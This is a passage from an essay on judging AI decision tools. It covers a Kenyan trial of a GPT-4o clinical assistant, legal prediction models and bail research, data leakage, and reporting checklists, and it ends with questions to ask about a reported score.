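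*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers an assistant based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers provide much of the country's primary care. The assistant read their notes as they typed and flagged problems. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses.

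Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the study around a fall from 2% to 1%, so a smaller benefit would have been hard to detect. They estimate that a trial of rare events such as deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

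Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found that assisted officers were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71). Officers could copy the assistant's text into their notes, however, so the ratings may partly reflect better writing. A buyer who saw only these ratings would expect a larger effect on patients than the trial found.

High accuracy does not rule out harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated 1,469 records from the same network of clinics in 2024. The assistant's guidance followed local guidelines in 99% of visits, but reviewers found actively harmful advice in 7.8%. That advice reached the final notes in 67 visits. In 118 visits, the clinician removed a risk that had been in the first draft.

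The software developers Fan and colleagues surveyed wanted a tool to predict which code changes would be merged, but that doesn't show that reviewers would make better decisions with one.

### Legal uses that the evidence can support

In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan judge legal tools by whether the task has a clear correct answer and whether the model has the information that determines it. Predicting court rulings does poorly on the second criterion. They would accept a well-tested model that helps lawyers find common errors in briefs, as long as lawyers can ignore it, but not one that makes decisions or gives a decision-maker final recommendations.

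Their favoured example is a tool at the US Social Security Administration that checks benefits decisions for mistakes likely to get them sent back on appeal, such as a denial that never addresses one of the applicant's medical claims. The tool can fairly use the judge's text as input, because the user wants to check that text. They are much more sceptical of risk scores. The Public Safety Assessment's developers used 1.5 million cases from across the United States, but the rate of violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, was a tenth of the rate in those data.

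Medvedeva and McBride are more open to forecasting, provided that researchers name the user, the use and the stage of the case, and check that the user would have the data at that stage. The user also affects what the tool must explain. A lawyer can supply the legal reasons for a forecast, but someone without a lawyer needs reasons from the tool and could lose money on a hopeless claim that it rates highly. Medvedeva and McBride oppose any use by judges, even to check a draft ruling, and worry that judges would start to align their decisions with the tool.

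Some researchers, including Medvedeva and Üstun, value models of decided cases for analysis, and the bail research is the best support for this view. Kleinberg and others trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions and found that following it would have reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it applied their general approach more consistently than they did. They also found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge and so released high-risk people accused of minor offenses.

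The inputs in that study were on file before the hearing. A model trained on the facts as judges wrote them lacks that safeguard, so a "factor" it finds may be a drafting habit. In the Strasbourg data, for example, paragraph numbers seemed to influence the outcome. Analysis of decided cases therefore needs protection from leakage as much as forecasting does, even if nobody intends to use the model on an open case.

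### Reporting when each input became available

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, researchers should describe the intended users and purpose, and define how and when they measured each input and the outcome. The AMIE researchers followed TRIPOD-LLM, the version for language models. The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI, the equivalent for randomised trials of AI.

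Knowing when an input was measured isn't enough. A paper could correctly report when staff took a blood sample, as in the thyroid example, but the model could still have received the result before any doctor had seen it. A variable-availability statement would list, for each input, when the intended user could first read it. For text, it should also give the time of the last edit.

Stating when each input became available can't stop a researcher from using late information, and the hospital databases' warnings about diagnosis codes didn't either. But a reviewer who saw "discharge diagnosis: available after discharge" in a paper on predicting deaths in hospital would know to ask how the model could use that diagnosis while the patient was still in hospital.

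### Questions to put to a reported score

- Who would use the tool, and what would they be deciding at that moment?
- Could they have read every input by then, in the wording that the test used?
- Who wrote the text, and did they know or suspect the outcome?
- What would a program score if it always gave the most common answer?
- Did the people who would use the tool take the same test, and what do they normally know that it left out?
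- Does the answer key record what happened, or what somebody decided?
- Which cases are missing because nobody could observe their outcome?
- Has anyone compared decisions made with and without the tool, and did clients or patients end up better off?
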